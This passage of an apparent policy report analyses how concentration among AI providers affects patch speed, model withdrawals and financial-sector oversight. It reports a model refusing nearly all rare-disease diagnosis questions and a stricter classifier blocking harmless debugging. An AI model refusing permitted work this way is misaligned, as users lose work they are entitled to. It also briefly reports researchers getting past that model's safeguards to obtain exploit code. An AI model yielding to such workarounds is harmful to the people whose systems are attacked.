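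Google has limited control over how fast fixes reach Android phones. It writes fixes for the system, but manufacturers usually have to adapt them to their own phones, sometimes with help from chip makers and network operators, before owners get them. Google now sends some updates to phones directly. AI models that several cloud providers resell could have a similar problem, since a developer's change might not reach every cloud on the same day.

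Businesses that ran their own web servers were slower still. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, followed more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations that used Apache, a free web server, between 2000 and 2018. Six months after an update for a severe flaw was released, about 76 per cent of the affected organisations had not installed it. At that pace, it would take about 15 months for half of them to update. News that an update fixed a severe flaw did not prompt firms to act sooner. In 2017, attackers stole the private information of over 143 million people from Equifax through a flaw in its server software, two months after a fix became available.

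Firms that used cloud hosting installed updates sooner, and firms with technically complex websites took longer. More careful firms may also be more likely to choose the cloud, so hosting may not cause the whole difference. But Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that the firm characteristics they could observe explained little about how firms handled updates. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between organisations, as the mixture model assumes.

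In Cyentia's data, small, medium and large organisations also took similar times to close flaws. Large ones have more staff but more systems to fix. The most popular websites in the Heartbleed study may have done better because their whole business depends on one main service. A model provider is more like those websites than like a large manufacturer with thousands of old machines, but its customers may not be, and they still have to patch their own agents and tools.

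When a fix has to be made in many separate programs, shared code makes it slower to reach everyone. *The Attack of the Clones*, a 2015 study, followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. When two programs contained the same faulty code, their fixes could arrive up to 118 days apart. Anyone who had both programs remained exposed through the one fixed later, even after updating the other. An organisation whose agents use several tool servers built on the same library would have the same problem.

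### Tool servers

Recent research on servers that use MCP, the common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has found many flaws but does not give a patch half-life. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 flaws and rated 14 critical, possibly because these servers often have privileged access to files and databases. Most of the records lack the exact publication dates needed to work out how long a fix took to spread.

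*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers from a national vulnerability database and GitHub project pages. It studies how maintainers respond to reports, which concerns the writing of fixes. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked at servers in use. It confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the open internet in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for weaknesses, equal to about 2 per cent of the more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses that a scan in May had estimated worldwide. Testing a server on one date does not show how long its owner takes to install an update.

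The older studies suggest that fixes could spread at very different speeds. Some agents download the latest version of a tool server each time they start it, so both fixes and malicious releases could spread among them as quickly as Chrome updates. Tool servers that a company installed once and pinned are more like the Apache servers. Repeating the tests on the same servers every week and recording each one's version would show how many fall into each group.

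### Does competition make vendors patch faster?

Hosting speeds up the installation of fixes, but small companies can host their software too, so faster installation is not by itself an argument for concentration. The claim that dominant providers are quicker needs separate evidence on how long vendors take to write fixes.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) examined flaws shared by several vendors. Vendors patched sooner when rivals in the same market had the same flaw, and also when companies in other markets did. An earlier version of the work, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), found that competition for customers brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. The threat that another vendor's patch would reveal the flaw brought it forward by about 24 days. Companies with 10 per cent higher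 sales of a product patched about 2.5 days sooner, which supports the scale argument, but the effect of competition was far larger.

Jo found nearly the opposite for web browsers in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (2017), which analysed 586 cases of a browser maker patching a flaw between 2007 and 2016. Browser makers released patches about five days sooner when they had one fewer competitor, and roughly nine to eleven days sooner when H rose by 0.1. But those with more than 40 or 50 per cent of the market were slower, and having fewer competitors helped them less. Jo reached the same conclusions with data from 2009 to 2018 in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024).

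Jo's theory explains why the result can go both ways. Browser makers do not charge users, so they compete on quality alone, and each one's share of undecided users depends on how its security compares with its rivals'. With n equal firms, and a fraction B of users who never switch, each firm chooses a level of security proportional to

√((1 − B) × (n − 1) / n²)

A monopolist invests nothing in security, because better security would not win it any users. Investment per firm is highest when two firms compete. With five firms, each invests 80 per cent as much as it would with two, and with ten, 60 per cent as much, because a firm with many rivals gains fewer users from an improvement. Loyal users reduce investment however many firms compete. If half of all users never switch, it falls by 29 per cent.

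Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 cases in Jo's browser study, so the results may partly reflect Microsoft's habits. Jo also considered only flaws that vendors had already patched. The result from Arora and colleagues may be a better guide to AI providers, because the vendors they studied sold many kinds of software and AI providers mostly charge for access. Both studies are still evidence against relying on one provider that customers cannot easily leave.

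In Jo's data, outside pressure affected patch speed more than the number of rivals did. Patches came about 50 days sooner when the research programme that reported a flaw disclosed it after a fixed period, such as the 90 days Google's Project Zero gives vendors. A rival's patch puts less pressure on a hosted provider, because the rival can repair its own service without publishing anything that reveals the flaw. Researchers who report a flaw can still set a deadline, and customers could ask for one in their contracts.

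### When the update is the fault

A channel that delivers fixes to everyone can deliver mistakes just as quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages.

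A *staged rollout* sends an update to a small share of systems first and continues only if they keep working. For example, a provider might update 1 per cent of systems, wait eight hours, update another 9 per cent, wait 16 hours and then update the rest. If a fault shows up in the first stage, it reaches only 1 per cent of systems. But the average system gets the update about 22 hours later than if all were updated at once.

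Whether staging is worth the delay depends on the update. Suppose one update in 1,000 stops a system for 24 hours. Staging then saves an average of 0.024 hours of downtime per system per update, so it is worthwhile unless an hour of exposure to the flaw does more than about a thousandth as much harm as an hour of downtime. If nobody outside the company knows about the flaw, exposure does very little harm, so a hosted provider can usually wait. Once attackers are using the flaw, the same delay may be a mistake.

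The provider of a hosted model can restore the old version itself, which is an advantage over software that runs on customers' machines, like CrowdStrike's. But releasing an update in stages catches crashes more easily than bad answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who had seemed to like it.

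Even a successful update can break some agents. A developer may build an agent that relies on the model giving dates in a certain format or asking before it deletes a file, although the provider never promised either. If the provider improves the model without telling customers, the agent may fail even though its owner has changed nothing. The owner will probably look for the fault in their own code first.

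Some providers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same for as long as the provider offers it. Customers can then test a new version before they switch, but a correction to the model reaches each customer only when that customer switches. A provider can reduce this problem by separating urgent security changes from general improvements and sending only the security changes to everyone at once. That is easier for the software around a model than for the model itself, since retraining a model to refuse one kind of attack can change its other answers.

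### Less time to patch

Attackers were getting faster long before they had help from AI. According to Kandek, 80 per cent of critical flaws in 2004 had a published method of attack within 60 days. By 2008 and 2009, many had one in less than ten days. *The Attack of the Clones* found that when such a method appeared, owners had typically patched at most 14 per cent of vulnerable computers.

AI systems that find flaws and write attack code can shorten the gap further. The table uses the half-life model, with a half-life of 30 days, to show the effect on owners who do not apply fixes faster. The relevant exposure is the average time a system remains vulnerable after attacks begin, which is E multiplied by the share of systems still vulnerable on the day they begin.

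| Attacks begin | Systems still vulnerable | Average exposure to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the fix | 25% | 11 days |
| 10 days after the fix | 79% | 34 days |
| 1 day after the fix | 98% | 42 days |

To keep the average at 11 days when attacks begin after one day, owners would have to cut the half-life from 30 days to about eight.

AI also increases the number of flaws people find, including those that developers find and fix in their own software. More discoveries should make software safer in the long run, but each fix is another update for owners to install. If a system has 20 flaws a year and each stays open for an average of 43 days after the fix is released, about 2.4 are open at any moment, and with 40 flaws a year, about 4.7 are. A hosted service that installs each fix in two days would have about 0.2 open, even with 40 flaws a year. AI-assisted discovery therefore strengthens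 the case for hosting, as long as the provider can write and test its own fixes as fast as people find new flaws.

*ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported in May that the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, had told them to fix technology flaws sooner. American regulators had set no formal expectations by then. In July the ECB gave banks until 31 October to close AI-related security gaps (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

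In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the FCA and the Bank of England warned in November that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. They published non-binding practices for firms, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). Reuters reported that Denis Beau, first deputy governor of the Bank of France, suggested on 2 December that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches.

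A deadline that everyone met would shorten exposure most for the slowest owners. With a 30-day half-life, a 14-day limit would cut average exposure from 43 days to 12. But a bank can meet such a deadline only for software it controls. If the flaw is in a model or tool it rents, the bank has to wait for the provider and may not be able to check whether the repair is finished.

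## When a provider withdraws, suspends or restricts a model

A provider that can repair a hosted model for all its customers at once can also switch it off for all of them, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a government orders it to. The network research by Albert and colleagues does not model this kind of shutdown, because its nodes fail by accident or under attack and have no owner who can remove them.

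Customers lose access to the model, as they would in an outage, but engineers cannot restore it because nothing is broken. The model stays unavailable until someone changes the decision, which can take weeks.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, in any country, from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected security partners could use. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

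Customers had almost no warning. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said the order gave no details of the security concern. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer.

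Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion could have used the model for three days at most, and a company seeking a court order has reason to describe its losses in strong terms.

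Most users had an easy substitute, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Anthropic lost little business on OpenRouter, a gateway that many developers use. Its share of traffic there fell from 20.7 per cent in the week Fable 5 launched to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of the suspension, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). But total traffic was growing, and Anthropic's own traffic in that last week was about a fifth higher than in the week before the launch.

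The same analysis attributes the rise of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from zero to 6.7 per cent of traffic to the suspension. But Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and many people would have tried a new model anyway. The zero starting point also leaves out its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which had about 2 per cent of traffic before the order.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. It compared the merge rate (the share of proposed code that projects accepted) of people who had used Fable 5 in Claude Code with that of a control group. Many of the Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The paper found that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done. The comparison assumes that, without the suspension, the two groups' merge rates would have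 changed in the same way from day to day. It also covers only coding, and developers may have kept up their merge rate by attempting easier tasks or checking the model's work more closely.

If the finding holds more widely, the suspension did much less damage than its length suggests. It lasted 18 days, or 432 hours, about eight times the 53 hours that claude.ai would be down in a year at its 2026 rate. An agent that could run only on Fable 5 lost all 432 hours. An agent that switched to Opus 4.8 lost only the difference in output between the two models, which would have to be about 12 per cent for the suspension to do as much damage as a year of ordinary outages.

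The timing also limited the damage, because few companies could have rebuilt their work around a model in three days. Losing a model they had relied on for a year would have been much harder.

### A model that answers less than before

Fable 5 returned with a stricter *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it flags as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The benchmark group BridgeMind reported that the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, but nobody has independently verified the result.

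Restrictions can make a model useless for one kind of work while it still works normally for other tasks. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions from RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none, and their first diagnosis was right in 21 to 28 per cent of cases.

According to Anthropic's documentation, blocked requests passed to Opus 4.8, but the test logs listed Fable 5 as the responding model for all 1,945 refusals across the study's benchmarks. Each refusal arrived as an empty answer with a refusal code. A gateway that switches models only after errors or timeouts would probably pass that empty answer on to the agent. Customers who want a backup model for refusals have to check for them separately.

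Governments can also limit who gets a model at launch. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a preview for roughly 20 organisations, with the US government controlling access, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Nobody lost a model they already had, but within two weeks the same government had restricted the newest models of two rival companies, so its decisions could disrupt all American providers at once. A company that uses Claude with GPT as its backup is protected against a decision by Anthropic or OpenAI, but not against a government order covering both.

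### Eleven weeks' notice

OpenAI gave far more warning when it decided to stop supplying the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX, which owns the AI company behind Grok, had completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. It also refused to supply future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

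Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Other providers were ready to fill the gap, and Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, 2026).

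Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but this would not have worked for background agents, scheduled automations or the command-line version, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). The cut-off would therefore have been a bigger problem for people running unattended agents than for people typing requests.

OpenAI did not cut off access. It granted an extension on 12 November without setting a new end date, and on 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and gives more developers access to Astra. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI has not explained why it changed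 its mind. Developers who had already moved their agents to another model turned out not to have needed to.

Customers have little legal protection in such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that EU rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice, but do not cover a provider that drops its customers. Nobody has ruled on whether those rules apply to model APIs.

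### Retirement

Providers replace old models with new ones, so anyone who rents a model for long enough will see it retired. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many paying users protested, and OpenAI restored their access within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, argues that people develop habits and expectations around a particular model that may not carry over to a replacement, even one that does the same job. Companies that have spent months adjusting an agent's instructions to one model face a similar problem, and the agent can also lose its history in a switch.

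Small providers can disappear altogether. The same study cites research in which some users of Soulmate AI, a companion chatbot that shut down, described the loss as a death. Large providers retire models too, but they usually offer a newer one.

Notice matters because it gives customers time to prepare. Suppose a customer needs m days to choose, test and install a replacement, receives n days' notice, and loses the model for T days. Assuming the customer starts work as soon as the notice arrives, it is without a working model for

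min(T, m − n) days

or for none at all if n is larger than m. The table uses m = 30.

| Case | Notice | Length of withdrawal | Days without a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | About 90 minutes at most | 18 days | 18 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | About 15 days | Permanent | 15 |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor, if OpenAI had gone ahead | 76 days | Permanent | 0 |

A customer that has already tested a substitute has an m close to zero and loses almost nothing in any of these cases. For other customers, a temporary withdrawal without warning can do more harm than a permanent one with eleven weeks' notice.

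### Why somebody should have the switch

The power to withdraw a model is also a safety measure. If a provider discovers that a model helps attackers or behaves dangerously, it can stop the model everywhere, add a filter or close a single account. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by applying the new classifier for every Fable 5 user, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Nobody can impose such changes on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

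Anthropic objected to the June order but wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts. OpenAI gave a similar reason for keeping Astra from Cursor, saying it was more accountable for how customers used more capable models.

Withdrawing a model prevents less harm when other available models can do the same things. Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If so, the suspension hardly limited what attackers could do. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had other reasons for acting. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics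 of AI access, risks of dependence* relays a report that officials restricted Mythos partly because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to it.

Concentration makes withdrawing a model more effective against some dangers than others. If the model itself causes harm, for example by deleting files it should leave alone, a provider that serves 60 per cent of agents can stop the problem in all of them with one decision. Withdrawal is less effective against an attacker, who needs only one capable model. Switching off 95 per cent of the market achieves little if a model in the remaining 5 per cent is just as useful for the attack.

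A suspension would harm fewer people if the provider could block only the users an order covers. In June, Anthropic had to cut off American customers because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such checks, American users would keep access under a similar order, but a company in London or Bangalore would still lose it.

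### Open-weight models as a fallback

A customer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer decides. Several clouds can also host the same model, so a customer that loses one host can move to another without adapting its agents to a new model.

Open-weight models were good enough for many coding tasks by the summer of 2026. *Quantitative Analysis* collects reports that GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on several long coding tests at a sixth of the cost, and that it found software flaws better than Claude Code in a test by the security company Semgrep. Users' opinions were mixed, and some complained that the model went in circles. It also used about 42,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. If "a sixth of the cost" refers to the price per token, GLM-5.2 cost a little less than half as much per task.

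However, Fable 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems. It solved 80.3 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 solved 58.6 per cent, according to The Next Web. A customer that fell back on a model of GPT-5.5's standard could expect about twice as many failures on tasks like these. The gap may be different now, since OpenAI has released its GPT-6 models. It also matters more for difficult work than for routine work such as sorting emails, which a weaker model may do equally well.

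Running a large open-weight model takes specialised chips, and most companies would rent them from a cloud provider, which can also end the arrangement. Reflection, an American developer of open models, is paying SpaceXAI $150 million a month for computing capacity through 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). If SpaceXAI did so, Reflection could lose the means to train new models, although its customers would keep any they had already downloaded.

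### Weighing withdrawals against the harm they prevent

The total loss from withdrawals in a year is roughly the number of withdrawals, times the share of agents that depend on the withdrawn model, times the average loss per agent. An agent with a working substitute loses the difference in quality while the model is unavailable. An agent without one loses all its output for the number of days given by the formula above. The benefit is the harm that the provider or government prevents by stopping the model, minus the harm attackers can still do with other models.

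It is very uncertain how often governments will suddenly order a model withdrawn from the market. Companies have sold access to large language models through APIs since 2020, and such an order may have happened only once. If these orders arrived at random and at a constant rate, one in about six and a half years would be consistent with anything from nearly one a year to one every 250 years. The rate is probably not constant, because governments have more reason to intervene as models become better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

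Customers can measure their losses from a withdrawal more easily than outsiders can judge the harm it prevents. A company can block its agents' main model for a day, record how much work they finish on the substitute, and count how many have no substitute. To judge that harm, outsiders would need to know what the model let attackers do that other models did not. After a suspension, a government could give independent testers the evidence behind its order and have them try the same attacks on every widely available model, including open-weight ones.

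## Keeping the large providers and supervising them

A government can let customers keep relying on a few large AI providers and supervise those companies as infrastructure, much as it supervises electricity grids and payment systems. This is a middle course between ordering a model off the market and leaving its provider alone, and financial regulators in the EU and the UK have started to take it. Supporters accept that large providers have advantages, but they doubt that customers choosing for themselves will arrive at a safe mix of suppliers.

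### When everyone diversifies in the same way

Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) stated the doubt precisely for banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, written after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail. But if many banks spread their money over the same assets, the chance that several fail together can rise.

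Two firms and two assets are enough to show this. Suppose each asset has an 8 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of its value in a year and a 2 per cent chance of losing everything, independently of the other. A firm fails if it loses more than 40 per cent of its money. (These numbers are invented.)

If each firm puts all its money into a different asset, any fall in that asset ruins it. If both firms hold half of each asset, a 60 per cent fall in one asset costs them only 30 per cent, and both survive. They fail if either asset becomes worthless, or if both fall by 60 per cent. The chance of that is

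(1 − 0.98²) + 0.08² = 0.046

| | Chance that a given firm fails | Chance that only one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm holds a different asset | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both firms hold half of each asset | 4.6% | 0% | 4.6% |

Splitting the money makes each firm more than twice as safe but makes a joint failure 4.6 times as likely. With these numbers, splitting the money is worse for the economy if losing both firms does more than five times as much harm as losing one.

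Beale and colleagues found that, in their models, the banks' level of risk and the differences between their holdings together explained most of the cost of multiple failures. They suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another.

### From assets to AI providers

Firms that buy AI services often use only the provider that looks best, and their competitors pick the same one. Suppose providers A and B fail independently, with A down 0.5 per cent of the time and B down 1 per cent. Two firms that both choose A are each down for about 44 hours a year, always at the same time. If one of them moved to B, they would be down together for only about 26 minutes a year, but the firm that moved would double its own downtime to 88 hours.

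The move would benefit the market if a joint stoppage did more than about three times the harm of a single one. But the firm that moves bears all the extra downtime and shares the benefit with everyone else, so neither firm has much reason to move. Economists call such side effects on others externalities, and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, devoted an annex of its report on AI to them (ESRB, 2025).

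If both firms use A but can switch to B at once, they stop only when A and B are down together, which is again about 26 minutes a year. Although they have diversified in exactly the same way, a joint failure is no more likely than if they had used separate providers without backups.

The problem that Beale and colleagues describe therefore arises when losing one part is enough to bring down the whole firm. A firm has this problem if it runs its planning agent on one provider and its checking agent on another, with no substitute for either. It also has this problem if its backup provider lacks the capacity to serve all of provider A's customers. A supervisor who only counts a firm's providers will not see whether the firm has this problem.

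### The warnings of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, several official bodies described shared AI providers as a risk to financial stability, relying on different kinds of evidence.

*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (Weistroffer, 2026), published by the ECB, finds that the same technology can expose banks and asset managers to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The paper draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new academic work. About 20 per cent of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. The paper cautions that surveys from different sources are not directly comparable, and it calls for better data on AI use and stronger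 oversight of critical providers. Surveys can measure how many firms are exposed to a provider, but not how often that provider will fail or how much damage a joint failure would do.

A companion analysis of cyberattacks, *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), is summarised by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg in *ЕЦБ предупреди за опасни кибератаки с ИИ*. According to Vesti.bg, its main findings are that euro-area banks generally have strong cyber security, but depend on a few outside suppliers and do not all have the same access to the most advanced AI models. Unequal access matters if banks need such models to find their own flaws before attackers do.

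The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, reached a similar view. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the committee wrote that more capable agents and open-weight models were deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers", and it pointed to recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control agents. According to Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank also said that outages at Microsoft and Google showed why financial institutions should not rely on a single provider of critical software.

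Those outages are good evidence that a fault at one supplier can stop many firms, but weaker evidence for the remedy. In Google's case, copies in its other London zones might have protected many customers without a second provider. The outages also don't show whether the same firms would have lost more or fewer hours with smaller suppliers.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also considered what happens when many agents at different institutions react to similar information. If the agents all sold at once, they could make a market fall faster even if every provider were working perfectly, so supervising providers' reliability would not prevent this.

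The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, an expert group the Bank co-chairs, published its own report on concentration. According to *Bank of England*, an article in the German financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung, the consortium's members wrote that concentration is not unique to AI, but that many organisations rely on comparatively few providers and resources. They attributed this reliance to poor visibility along the supply chain, dependence on managed services, and shortages of computing power and skilled staff. They also expected AI use to spread faster than providers became easier to replace. If they are right, the number of firms that could not cope without a particular provider will grow for some time.

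This diagnosis is expert judgement, which members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium reached in workshops. The consortium notes that their views are not those of the Bank or of their employers. Its members include employees of Amazon and Microsoft, so suppliers had a part in the diagnosis. According to its minutes, quoted by Raconteur, concentration stems from "underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing. On that view, breaking up today's providers would not keep the market dispersed for long.

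The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, focused more on the customers. It proposed 12 governance and risk-management principles for financial firms that adopt AI, according to the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2026). FSB chair Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI models are getting better at exploiting flaws and that concentrated, intertwined investments could lead to a market correction (TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*).

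Bailey's second warning, about investors' money, also matters to customers. The Bank describes the financing of AI as increasingly complex, circular and opaque. If investors pulled back, several providers could run short of cash at once, and a customer's backup provider might be one of them.

### Designation and what follows it

The EU's main tool is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems, report major incidents, and have an exit strategy for any supplier that supports a critical function. An AI system that supports a financial service falls under the same rules as any other software, as *The AI Resilience Gap* explains.

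The registers show regulators which suppliers the whole sector shares, information that no single bank has. The EU's three financial authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how important the dependent firms are, whether those firms use the supplier for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. In 2025 the authorities named 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

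One of the authorities then leads the oversight of each company. That authority can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes, and the company has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it will not. A company that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, a maximum of about half a per cent of a year's turnover.

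That penalty does not apply to a company that hands over everything regulators ask for and then rejects their advice. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. Such an order against a hub would cause the disruption that regulators want to prevent, so the threat is least believable against the most important providers. DORA gives regulators more power to make a provider disclose a weakness than to make it repair one.

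In the UK, the Treasury names companies as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee them. In April 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not promising to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Oversight of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began on 13 July, according to Stanciuc's *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (2026).

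On 17 November, Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury had designated a second group of firms, bringing the total to nine. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* adds that the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, and that the government expects the list to stay short.

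Under the UK rules, a critical third party must map the supply chain behind the services it provides to financial firms, test those services against severe scenarios and assess its own compliance every year. It must also report serious incidents to regulators and affected customers, and plan for an orderly end to those services. Financial firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

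As of 2 December 2026, neither list included a company whose main business is AI models. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but he gave no date. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected the first one to join soon.

Some models may fall under oversight sooner because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to them through their clouds. In the UK, that depends on whether the regulators count model access as a systemic service. UK Finance, the banking trade association, also points out that the Bank of England expects resilience from important technology suppliers that are not on the list.

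### Hardening and disclosure

Supervision could make one hub compare better with several smaller rivals in two ways. First, it can make the hub fail less often. Inspections and published failings give a provider that bears little of its customers' losses a stronger reason to avoid neglect.

The other way is disclosure, which may be worth more to a firm that already has a backup. Suppose its main and backup providers are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 53 minutes a year. If the correlation between their failures is 0.3, perhaps because both rent from the same cloud, they are down together for about 27 hours. A firm that learned about the shared cloud and switched to an independent backup would avoid about 26 of those hours. Halving the main provider's downtime would save a firm with an independent backup less than half an hour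 a year.

Firms get this benefit only if regulators share the information they collect. Suppliers' maps and banks' registers go to the regulators, and a bank cannot see its competitors' contracts. Regulators would have to warn firms whose main and backup suppliers share a cloud, or publish how much of the market depends on each supplier.

Existing tests also work better for outages than for wrong answers. UK financial firms must set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption they can accept, for each important service and show that they would stay within it in a severe but plausible crisis. Firms commonly express this limit as a length of time. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a credit model that keeps scoring applicants on time while it misjudges a new group of customers. The model never goes down, so it never breaches a limit measured in hours. The paper proposes that firms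 also set a limit on wrong output and decide in advance what they will fall back on.

Responsibility inside the firm is often split too. One team checks whether a model is fair and accurate and another plans for outages, but according to the same paper they rarely share a list of what the firm depends on.

### Could oversight make things worse?

One objection is that supervision entrenches the companies it covers. A bank may prefer a supplier that regulators already inspect, since that choice is easy to defend if something goes wrong. AI companies have shown interest in joining the EU regime, which fits this worry, though they may simply expect to be included and want a say in how the regime works. The UK rules forbid companies from presenting their status as an endorsement, but banks will still know which companies are supervised.

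Cost has the opposite effect. Rules that apply to every supplier burden small ones most, because paperwork costs about the same whatever the company's size. But both regimes put their extra duties only on the critical providers, so a small rival avoids them until it grows.

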